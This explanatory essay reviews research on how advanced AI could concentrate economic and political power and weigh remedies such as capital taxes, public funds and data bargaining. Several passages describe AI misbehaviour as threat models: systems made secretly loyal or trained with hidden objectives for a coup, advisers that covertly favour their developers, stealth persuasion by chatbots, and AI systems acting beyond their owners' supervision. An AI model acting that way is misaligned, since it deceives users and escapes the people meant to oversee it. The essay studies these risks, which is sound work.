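| Access to restricted models | Governments and companies choose the users | Anyone who meets published conditions gets access |
| Speed of AI research | Only the leader speeds up | Its rivals speed up as much |

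Open models can fall further behind closed models in capability even if their delay in months, the figure people quote most often, stays the same. Mozilla puts that delay at 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If progress became twice as fast and the delay stayed at 4.4 months, closed models could handle tasks about 3 times as long.

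Open models now trail closed ones by 93 days, barely changed from about three months in October 2025, which is less reassuring than it sounds. The trend in task length is more encouraging. Open models' task length has been doubling every 3.9 months, which would close the gap with closed models in about eleven months if the open and closed trends both continued. They may not, because open developers learn partly from closed models and would find it harder to overtake them than to follow.

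Ownership of chips has clearly become more concentrated, but the estimates end in 2025, before the largest year of spending so far. Figures on internal models are scarcer because outsiders see them only when a company allows it. Spending could indicate indirectly whether a developer is withholding its best models, since a developer that stopped selling them would normally have to cut its investment. If its investment kept growing without new products to fund it, the most likely explanations would be very patient investors, a government customer, or a model that earned more through the owner's internal use than it could through sales to the public.

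## From economic dependence to political control

People could lose their economic leverage without anyone gaining power over them, and a few companies could control the best AI in a country that still needed all its workers. The political fear attached to the Great Decoupling is that both will happen together, and that the people in charge of the AI will end up governing everyone else. Written out step by step, the argument has seven premises and a conclusion:

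1. AI does most of the work that growth depends on more cheaply than people can, so labour loses most of its value (assumed). Economic models show how this could happen, but physical work might keep people indispensable long after AI had taken over most desk work.
2. Employers and governments then need people's cooperation much less (partly supported). Workers who are easy to replace do have less bargaining power, but a government might still need human soldiers and police after it had stopped needing taxpayers.
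3. Votes, legal rights and property do not make up for the lost leverage (assumed). Oil money has helped autocrats stay in office, but it has had no clear effect on the survival of established democracies.
4. A few organisations control the most capable AI (supported), and their rivals do not catch up (assumed). The leading developers are still close together, and open-weight models are only months behind.
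5. A few people control those organisations, because AI has replaced most of the employees who could have refused to cooperate (assumed). AI companies have automated much of their programming, but they still depend on their staff.
6. Those few people can use AI to take over the government, or to get what they want without it (assumed). Having the best technology does not give anyone legal authority over courts or armies.
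7. Nobody stops them in time (assumed). Many powerful people would have good reason to try.
8. A small group therefore makes the important decisions with few effective checks.

The argument needs all seven premises to be true, so it can be improbable even if each premise is likely. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all seven are true would be only 21%. At 90% each, it would be 48%.

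However, a president with an automated army could seize power while most people still had jobs. The loss of work matters mainly because it would make such a seizure harder to reverse. People whose work had lost its value could no longer resist by striking, and the new rulers would have little reason to bargain with them.

### Three routes to control

In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describes three ways a lead in AI could turn into political control: seizing institutions, becoming rich enough to influence or bypass them, and weakening the public's ability to understand events and act together. Any of these would be a big change from the present, when no country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

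The first route is a coup, as in the earlier example, in which AI replaces most of the people plotters would otherwise need. A head of state might have military systems built to obey one person instead of the law, or someone at an AI company might make its systems secretly loyal to them. Researchers have already trained AI models with hidden objectives, though so far the objectives have been simple and easy to detect.

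Small groups have sometimes taken power even without AI. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Such coups work when the rest of the army stands aside, perhaps because its officers are confused or want to avoid bloodshed. Automation could help or hinder plotters. It would supply them with helpers that never refuse orders, but an automated army that reliably obeyed the law would not stand aside out of confusion or fear. Someone who had seized one government would still be far from making all the important decisions, because no single institution makes them all today.

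The second route is wealth, which already buys political influence. Today, rich people who want a lot done have to find, persuade and organise suitable workers. With AI, they could pay for more computing instead. Hadshar expects this to strengthen the link between money and power. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would also have reason to put those companies' interests first.

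In the most extreme version, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. A country that started with half of world output and grew by 30% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would have 99% of the total after about 20 years. But Hadshar points out that the country or company would need to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the benefits of trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No country has that large a share now, so this version is unlikely unless a lead in AI first produces an enormous jump in income.

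In the third route, the public loses the ability to see what is happening and respond. Companies and governments might develop AI in secret, or events might move too fast for people to follow. People might also rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, or become targets of persuasion campaigns. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the three routes, and unlikely to be enough by itself. Researchers have since tested the persuasion part.

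### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

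| Persuader | Increase in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, they were still about four points behind the AI.

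The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

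In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21p, and one with a professional fundraiser by 7p. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in separate tests with 19,145 people that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

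These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Participants in those studies had also agreed to a conversation meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people covertly while they used it for everyday tasks. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had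 a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth as large as the open one.

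One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up arguments about basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the covert group never encountered such an argument. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more arguments and were no more persuaded, so a brief remark in a conversation about something else is probably a weak form of persuasion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

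The difference between 1 and 21 points is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last encountered an argument days or weeks earlier. If the 21 points faded as steeply as the effect in Hackenburg's study, only about 3 would remain after ten months.

The experiment is fairly reassuring about a company that secretly tells its chatbot to promote a policy. The company would gain little, might lose customers and could be caught by outsiders comparing the chatbot's answers over time. The experiment is less reassuring about biased advisers. A legislator who asks an AI system how to regulate AI companies has already raised the subject, so the system doesn't have to bring it up. Velez and colleagues also deliberately gave their chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to be persuasive.

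Who would gain from persuasive AI depends on who can use it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rich campaigns and governments could use it more than anyone else, though cheap access might help small charities compete. Even with equal access, developers could still decide which positions the AI would argue for.

### Elections that decide less

Hadshar worries most about the three routes in combination. Someone who takes over a government agency or a leading company can use its contracts to get richer and its secrecy to hide what is going on. They can use their wealth to buy media outlets and gain allies, who make further seizures of power easier. A confused public finds it harder to organise against any of this.

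Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company called Apex. It gets three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees AI, and supplies the council's computer systems. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's AI models predict an economic collapse. Voters consult AI advisers built by Apex and its merger partner, and get answers defending the merger. The president's proposal is dropped, although nobody has staged a coup or cancelled an election.

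In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how elections could continue under such conditions. Parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems, so the candidates are acceptable to the big technology companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the most generous payments wins. Voters are getting richer and have little reason to complain, while a small group decides on foreign policy, investment and what people hear about both.

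Fast technological change would also weaken elections. If AI made change four times as fast, a four-year term would contain 16 years' worth of change at the old pace, and voters would often be judging decisions that nobody could undo. The importance of elections would depend on whether a new government could reverse a decision that the people who controlled AI cared about, such as approval for a merger. High turnout and a change of president would be weak evidence that it could.

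### Carvalho's worst case

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores how three developments could turn a change in the labour market into a political collapse. This is a tail risk, meaning that it may be unlikely but would be catastrophic.

In the first, governments that want to stay ahead of China exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, finance them and protect them from competition. The companies use this advantage to buy energy suppliers, chip makers and firms that use AI, until much of the economy has fallen into what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole". They also gain power over their customers. An insurer might replace staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $4 million. Once the staff have gone, the supplier could raise its price towards $10 million, or higher if hiring and training new people would be expensive. The supplier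 would also have gained the power to stop production that workers once had. It could threaten to cut off a critic or a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

In the second, the rich no longer need the rest of society. Even a feudal lord depended on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and clean their house. The family pays no wages and sells nothing, so the government has little to tax. If many rich families did this, GDP would shrink, because it leaves out most of what households produce for themselves. In the national accounts this would look like a depression, even though the rich were producing plenty without workers.

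In the third, people become less skilled. Suppose an AI system programs better than 85% of human programmers. Students see less point in learning to program, so the same system might outperform 95% of the next generation without improving. Firms then have more reason to use AI, which discourages still more students.

Cheap AI that anyone could develop would weaken the first of these developments, as Carvalho acknowledges, but not the other two. The essay describes mechanisms without estimating their probability, and its evidence is mostly historical analogy, though it is firmer on repression. Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial recognition systems, and studies that Carvalho cites found that these systems helped suppress unrest.

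The story of self-sufficient families explains why the rich might neglect everyone else, but not why they would rule them. If the rich withdrew into estates run by robots, other people could work and trade with each other much as they do now. Those people would be in serious trouble only if the rich also owned most of the land and energy, or used force to stop them. Carvalho's worst case therefore depends heavily on who owns scarce resources and who controls the police.

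### How people could lose control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that people could lose power even if nobody set out to take it. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. One is explicit alignment, which comes from deliberate choices such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is implicit alignment, which exists because none of these systems can run without people. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. The financial reason for building schools, which Drago and Laine describe, is one example of it.

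AI could weaken both. Companies that insist on human decisions may lose to competitors that let AI decide faster. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but not for software. And once people expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop training for it, much as in Carvalho's example of the programmers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

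| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer, but their wishes direct a shrinking share of production | AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people cannot afford necessities |
| Culture | People create more than ever, but AI makes and selects most of what others see | Ideas spread among AI systems even if they harm people |
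| State | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians rely on AI to write and explain the law | The state treats its citizens as a risk to manage, under laws they cannot understand |

The least familiar claim, about culture, is that AI systems could keep an ideology going without any human followers. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Machines have already helped to spread a harmless idea. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

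Influence between the economy, the state and voters can do harm as well as good. A healthy state might correct a failing economy, and voters might correct the state, but for decades the tobacco industry used its profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could similarly use their profits to win weaker regulation, which would increase their profits further.

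Solving the problem in one area can shift it to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again but depend on a state that no longer needs them. If it regulates what AI systems publish, it gains power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would make it more vulnerable to manipulated public opinion. This is probably the paper's most useful idea, because it means people also have to consider what problems a safeguard could create elsewhere.

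The paper is less convincing about why an economy would stop serving people altogether. AI systems can spend money only if someone lets them, and as long as people own the companies, the profits belong to people. Tom Davidson, Hadshar's colleague, has raised a related objection about income from capital. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that owners may lose control in practice, because AI systems will act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. That may be true, but it is more speculative than the claim that workers will lose bargaining power.

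### A few people, or the machines

Hadshar expects a small group of people to give the orders. Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to AI systems instead, leaving even company executives unable to change what happens. 80,000 Hours treats the two dangers as overlapping, but it defines power concentration as requiring that some people stay in charge.

One could tell which has happened by looking at whether executives can overrule the AI. The head of a shipping company, for example, might let AI choose its routes, prices and investments. If she can overrule it without competitors bankrupting the company, she still has power. Otherwise, she is in charge only on paper. The first situation could also turn into the second if a few people used AI to push everyone else aside, and competition among themselves then forced them to leave more and more decisions to it.

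Having more AI developers makes it harder for any one person to take over, but it also adds to the pressure to let AI make decisions. A single developer could move slowly and keep people in charge, but only very few people. Rules that required human approval for important decisions would help with both problems if they applied to every competitor. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rules would last, because each company and country would gain by evading them.

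### Objections

Powerful people usually resist losing power. Legislators, judges, generals and most billionaires would lose out if a small group took over, and 80,000 Hours counts this among its main reasons for hope. To stop a takeover, they would have to notice it in time and trust one another enough to act. They would also be defending their own positions rather than everyone's, so their resistance is better protection against a dictator than against an oligarchy. A deal between a few hundred executives and officials could satisfy all of them and still leave the public with no say.

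The historical record is also reassuring, because mature democracies almost never have coups and elected leaders rarely turn democracies into dictatorships. However, this record comes entirely from countries where soldiers and officials were people who could refuse orders. It will become a weaker guide as governments automate their armies. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. A first weapon is a long way from an automated army, so legislators probably still have years to decide whom such machines must obey.

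Competition between AI developers may continue, which would limit what any one of them could do. Customers who suspected a chatbot of bias, as some did in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, could switch to another. But competition does not protect people from a government with its own AI systems, or from policies that all the developers want. Competition could also end if one company pulled far ahead by automating its research or, as Carvalho warns, if a government limited the number of developers for the sake of national security.

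The most hopeful objection is that societies have adapted before. The industrial revolution brought decades of misery for many workers, but industrial countries later introduced universal suffrage, public schools and pensions. Carvalho attributes these reforms to the fear of revolution and the need for a cooperative workforce. If AI removed both motives, people could not count on similar reforms. They would have to secure new protections while their work still gave them leverage, as it does in 2026.

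Early safeguards against one group taking power can help another group take it. Government supervision would make it harder for an AI company to seize power, but easier for the officials supervising it. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests that several independent bodies, including Congress and outside auditors, should have access to any system too dangerous to release widely.

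## Whether ownership, taxes or votes can replace the bargaining power of work

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues against Kulveit and colleagues that people who earn no wages can still draw large incomes from what they own. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%. Owners wouldn't need business sense, because AI could invest for them.

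This is a good reply to the fear that machines will take economic power from people as a whole, but it does little for people who own nothing. Davidson himself says that only a small fraction of people would own the capital, and he expects economic power to become very concentrated among them.

### Who owns capital now

The richest 1% of American households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, while the bottom half holds 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The average household in the top 1% is therefore about 700 times as rich as the average in the bottom half.

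Ownership of company shares, which automation would probably make more valuable, is even more unequal. The richest 1% own more than half of all shares, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The bottom half owned 1.1% early this year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). If all income came from shares and nobody's holdings changed, the bottom half would receive about 1% of national income.

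Trammell and Patel also point out that housing makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of households, and an ordinary house adds nothing to an automated economy. Much of the new wealth from AI is in private companies, which small investors usually cannot buy into. The gap is also widening within the top 1%. The wealth of the richest 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68%, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

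Rudolf Laine argues that the wealth people hold when AGI arrives could permanently determine their social positions. Today talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and had far more to spend, but SpaceX attracted exceptional people and overtook it. With AGI, anyone who could afford the chips could run copies of the best engineer, so nobody could overtake the rich through talent and hard work. Laine doubts that politics would correct this, citing historical research which found that large falls in inequality always followed a war, a revolution, a plague or the collapse of a state.

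If one person has $10,000, a family has $10 billion, and both reinvest everything at 30% a year, the family stays a million times as rich forever. Trammell and Patel expect such gaps to widen, because the rich save more and get better returns. If the family earned 32% instead, the ratio would double about every 45 years. An heir could still squander a fortune, but would then have no way to earn it back.

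Ownership might not protect even the rich. Like Christiano, Fernando Borretti points out in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that owners depend on the state to enforce their claims. A government that seizes companies today harms itself, because managers, scientists and investors lose their reason to make an effort, but AI systems would keep working for a new owner. Borretti therefore expects a state in a serious war to take whatever it needs from owners who have no army and do no useful work. He thinks officials would lose their power next, because states that left decisions to AI would beat those that waited for people.

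Borretti treats the state as a single actor, whereas Christiano's defence of formal institutions depends on courts, voters and officials who check one another. But if Borretti is right about the owners, his argument also offers some hope, because a democratic government could redistribute their wealth with little loss of output. The outcome would then depend on who controlled the state.

### Basic income

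People who lived on payments alone would have no work to withhold if someone cut those payments. Each proposal should therefore be judged mainly on whether it gives people power that others cannot easily take away, as well as an income.

Altman would fund a basic income with a tax on capital. Kalash's *The Abundance Paradox* describes versions funded by taxes on compute or on the profits from AGI. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of GDP. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same payment would take 1% of GDP. So if AI becomes as productive as its developers hope, cost is not the main problem with a basic income.

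The weakness is that a government can cut the payment. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor halved it to $1,022 because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Governments seldom dare to cut state pensions because pensioners vote, so the protection there comes from the vote rather than the payment. Kalash also considers a future in which AI companies pay people directly, as a kind of private welfare state. Recipients would then have no vote over the company that paid them.

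### Taxes on consumption, compute and capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) report in *The future of tax policy* that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. If wages make up half of national income, a 30% tax on them raises 15% of national income. The same tax rate would raise only 3% if wages fell to a tenth of national income.

In the technical paper behind that article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the response into two stages. In the first, people earn less from work but still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments should rely on taxing consumption, including AI services sold to the public. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing compute or robots at this stage because it would discourage useful investment. They compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser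 to Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.)

In the second stage, AI systems run companies on their own and use most resources for their own expansion. Human consumption would then be too small to tax, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If this capital were worth $100 trillion and grew by 20% a year, the tax would collect $4.8 trillion at the end of the first year and still leave the capital 15% larger than at the start.

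A consumption tax can pay for a basic income, but it does not redistribute control of capital. An owner who reinvests everything pays no tax and controls more capital each year. Trammell and Patel therefore want a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital, as the French economist Thomas Piketty proposed in 2013. They would also tax large inheritances heavily and top up small ones. In their view, only redistributing capital can keep "real power" widely spread.

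A single country would find such a tax hard to collect because new investment could go elsewhere, and higher returns would speed up that shift. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the investor would need almost a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At 100%, a return that Trammell and Patel think full automation could bring, this would take less than a year.

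The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax and the government takes half, investments have to earn 8% before tax. Companies abandon projects that earn less, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. A worldwide agreement would stop capital from moving, but it could not make people save. Albrecht also doubts that labour's share would ever reach zero. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year as better models appear, so capital would always have to earn more than that to keep outgrowing wages.

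Albrecht's objection is strong during a transition when most people still live on wages. It weakens as wages shrink, because the tax has less to take from workers, though slower growth would still reduce what governments could pay out later. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. Both sides here assume, without saying so, that governments will still be strong enough to tax the owners.

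Wealth that people have already saved is easier to tax without doing damage. Hemel (2024) explains in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* that a tax today cannot change past decisions, though it can change what people do next if they expect another. California's proposed Billionaire Tax Act, which Harpaz (2026) mentions in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, is a prominent attempt to tax existing wealth. Its sponsors designed it as a one-off 5% tax. Someone with $100 billion would owe $5 billion, which would pay for a lot of healthcare but barely reduce that person's influence.

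### Public funds and personal shares

A public wealth fund buys shares in AI companies and spends the returns on public services or dividends. Korinek and Lockwood favour such funds as a kind of insurance, because the public's income rises automatically if AI transforms the economy, and the public still earns a modest return if AI disappoints.

They also discuss windfall clauses, in which a company promises in advance to share exceptional profits. Suppose a company promised half of any profit above $1.2 trillion, about 1% of world output, and then earned $2 trillion. It would owe $400 billion, about $50 for every person on Earth. The promise would be worth little unless someone could enforce it in court.

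Owning shares does not always bring control. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a single "golden share" in US Steel, which pays no dividend but lets the president block some plant closures. A fund with holdings like the Intel stake would give the public money, while golden shares in AI companies would give the president control.

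A public fund could also create the problem that Drago and Laine fear, because a government that lived on its own investments would need its taxpayers less. Universal basic capital, which Korinek and Lockwood also discuss, avoids this by giving the shares to people, but people can sell them. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen came to own much of the country's industry. Voting shares that nobody could sell would last longer, although their owners could not turn them into cash in an emergency.

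The United States has begun giving people capital, on a small scale. Each child born between 2025 and 2028 gets $1,000 in an investment account, which would grow to about $3,400 by age 18 at 7% a year. Raising the bottom half's share of household wealth from 2.3% to 10% would mean transferring far more, about $13 trillion. That estimate is based on total household wealth of about $170 trillion, which is implied by the $55.0 trillion that the top 1% held early this year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

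### A share in controlling AI

People could also share the use of AI rather than its profits. In 2024 Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of compute to use, sell or donate. If OpenAI had divided all the compute it used at the end of 2025 among its billion users, each would have had about two and a half minutes a day on one H100 chip. A million people who pooled their minutes could have run about 1,700 chips around the clock, which is enough for serious research. But the company that ran the data centre could still have cut them off.

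The power to stop an AI system is harder to take away if several institutions hold it. Kalash expects governments and companies to end up sharing authority over AGI, because most governments lack the technical skill to build it and companies lack the legitimacy to govern it. This could leave the public out entirely. A stronger arrangement would require consent from several bodies, such as a court, a legislature and an elected citizens' board, before anyone used a powerful system for policing or war.

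If a would-be dictator had a 10% chance of capturing each of these bodies independently, the chance of capturing all three would be 0.1%. If one party appointed all their members, that chance could be close to 10%. Critics would say three vetoes are too slow for an emergency. Legislators could allow defensive uses in advance and require consent for everything else, but they would have to define "defensive" narrowly, because people who seize power often claim to be defending the country.

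### Bargaining over data

AI companies need what people write, measure and record. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate over this information, as unions negotiate over pay. The organisations would bargain over permitted uses and reporting duties as well as money.

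Individuals have little bargaining power because information costs almost nothing to copy, and companies can usually find a substitute for any one contributor. Suppose an AI company values the archives of 1,000 publishers at $100 million, but losing any one archive would cost it only $10,000. Publishers who negotiate separately could get at most $10 million in total, while as a group they could demand up to $100 million. Competition law may treat such a group as an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for explicit exemptions.

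A 2025 settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors shows that collective action can win compensation without winning a right to refuse. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, for having downloaded pirated copies. But the judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal, so the authors still could not refuse that use of their work.

Of these proposals, data bargaining is the most like a strike, because members can withhold something. Like a strike, it is weaker when companies can replace what is withheld. Companies already have copies of most older texts, and AI can produce some of its own training data. Vincent and colleagues also have newer information in mind, such as scientific data and records of how people use AI products. Withholding that information would give people leverage only until machines could collect equally good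 information themselves.

### Keeping people necessary

Drago and Laine would rather prolong the period in which the economy needs people. They want developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of agents that work alone, and to help small businesses train models on their own local knowledge. They would bar AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Later, each AI agent would act for a particular person and earn money for them. Much of this is the augmentation that Brynjolfsson recommends as a way out of the Turing Trap.

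The cost of keeping people in jobs that AI could do depends on how good the AI is. If AI can do a job for $20,000 a year and a person costs $60,000, keeping the person costs an extra $40,000 a year, or $400 billion a year for ten million such jobs. Competition would stop most companies from paying this voluntarily, so governments would have to subsidise the jobs or require them by law. Workers in these jobs would have an income but hardly any bargaining power, because they would be easy to replace.

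Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep human labour a bottleneck for ever, and Drago and Laine don't expect it to remain one either. Drago and Laine want to give many people a few more years to build up savings, skills and businesses of their own before machines can do everything. That is a sensible aim, but later events have weakened some of their evidence. In 2025 they cited the success of a coding tool that kept the programmer in charge, but AI has since taken over most of the coding at Anthropic.

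### Spreading AI without helping attackers

Access to open-weight models is more permanent than most of these measures, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. That includes copies held by terrorists. Suppose 100 million people have a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and one in ten million of them would try, making ten attempts. If three independent defences each stop 90% of attempts, the expected number of successes is 0.01. If all three have the same weakness, it could be as high as one.

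Drago and Laine want governments to pay for such defences on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. They suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases, and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They think people who care about liberty should support this work most of all, because frightened voters would probably accept central control of the technology after an AI-enabled catastrophe.

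Their reasoning is persuasive, but a developer can publish a model in an afternoon, while a national monitoring network takes years to build. Companies could instead offer dangerous models through a monitored service, which would make misuse easier to stop but would also let the companies decide who kept access. A more balanced approach would delay the release of weights only for models with a specific dangerous ability, and only until the relevant defence was working. Governments would need a deadline or an outside judge, since officials and companies that benefit from secrecy could always find another reason to wait.

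Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep power by being able to cause damage. Even if someone's work were worthless, others would still have to take them seriously if they could disrupt the economy. Trammell and Patel hope for a version of this that gives people a say without endangering the world. Such a version is hard to imagine, because a weapon that could deter the owner of a robot army could also kill many people nearby.

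### Why voters may need to act early

Taxes, public funds and limits on AI all depend on a state that keeps enforcing them, so the vote is more fundamental than any of them. The vote is also hard to take away in some countries. Changing the US constitution, for example, requires the approval of 38 states, so 13 can block an amendment. This protection works only while officials and armed forces obey the law. According to Laine, only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

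Drago and Laine propose strengthening elections by reforming campaign finance, speeding up courts and legislatures, and using AI to track which companies influence each law. Davidson thinks many problems of overseeing the state would be manageable if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests. People would need a choice of such systems, since one that secretly favoured its developer would make these problems worse.

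Voters can bind future owners more easily while employers and governments still need their work, because they can strike as well as vote. A public stake is also cheaper to buy early. A tenth of a group of companies worth $5 trillion costs $500 billion. If their value rose twentyfold, the same stake would cost $10 trillion, and the owners would have far more money to oppose the purchase.

Davidson sees less urgency. He argues that because gradual disempowerment is slow, people will understand it much better once it begins, and they can use AI to help them respond. This is a good reason not to settle tax rates now, and Korinek and Lockwood also advise governments to stay flexible. It is a weaker reason to postpone basic rights, because people's bargaining power would be falling while they gathered evidence.

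Alaska's history supports fixing the essentials early and leaving the details until later. Its voters put the oil fund into the state constitution in 1976, a year before the pipeline that made the state rich began carrying oil. The constitution forbids legislators to spend the fund's principal, which has survived half a century of budget disputes. The dividend rests on an ordinary law, so the governor was able to halve it.
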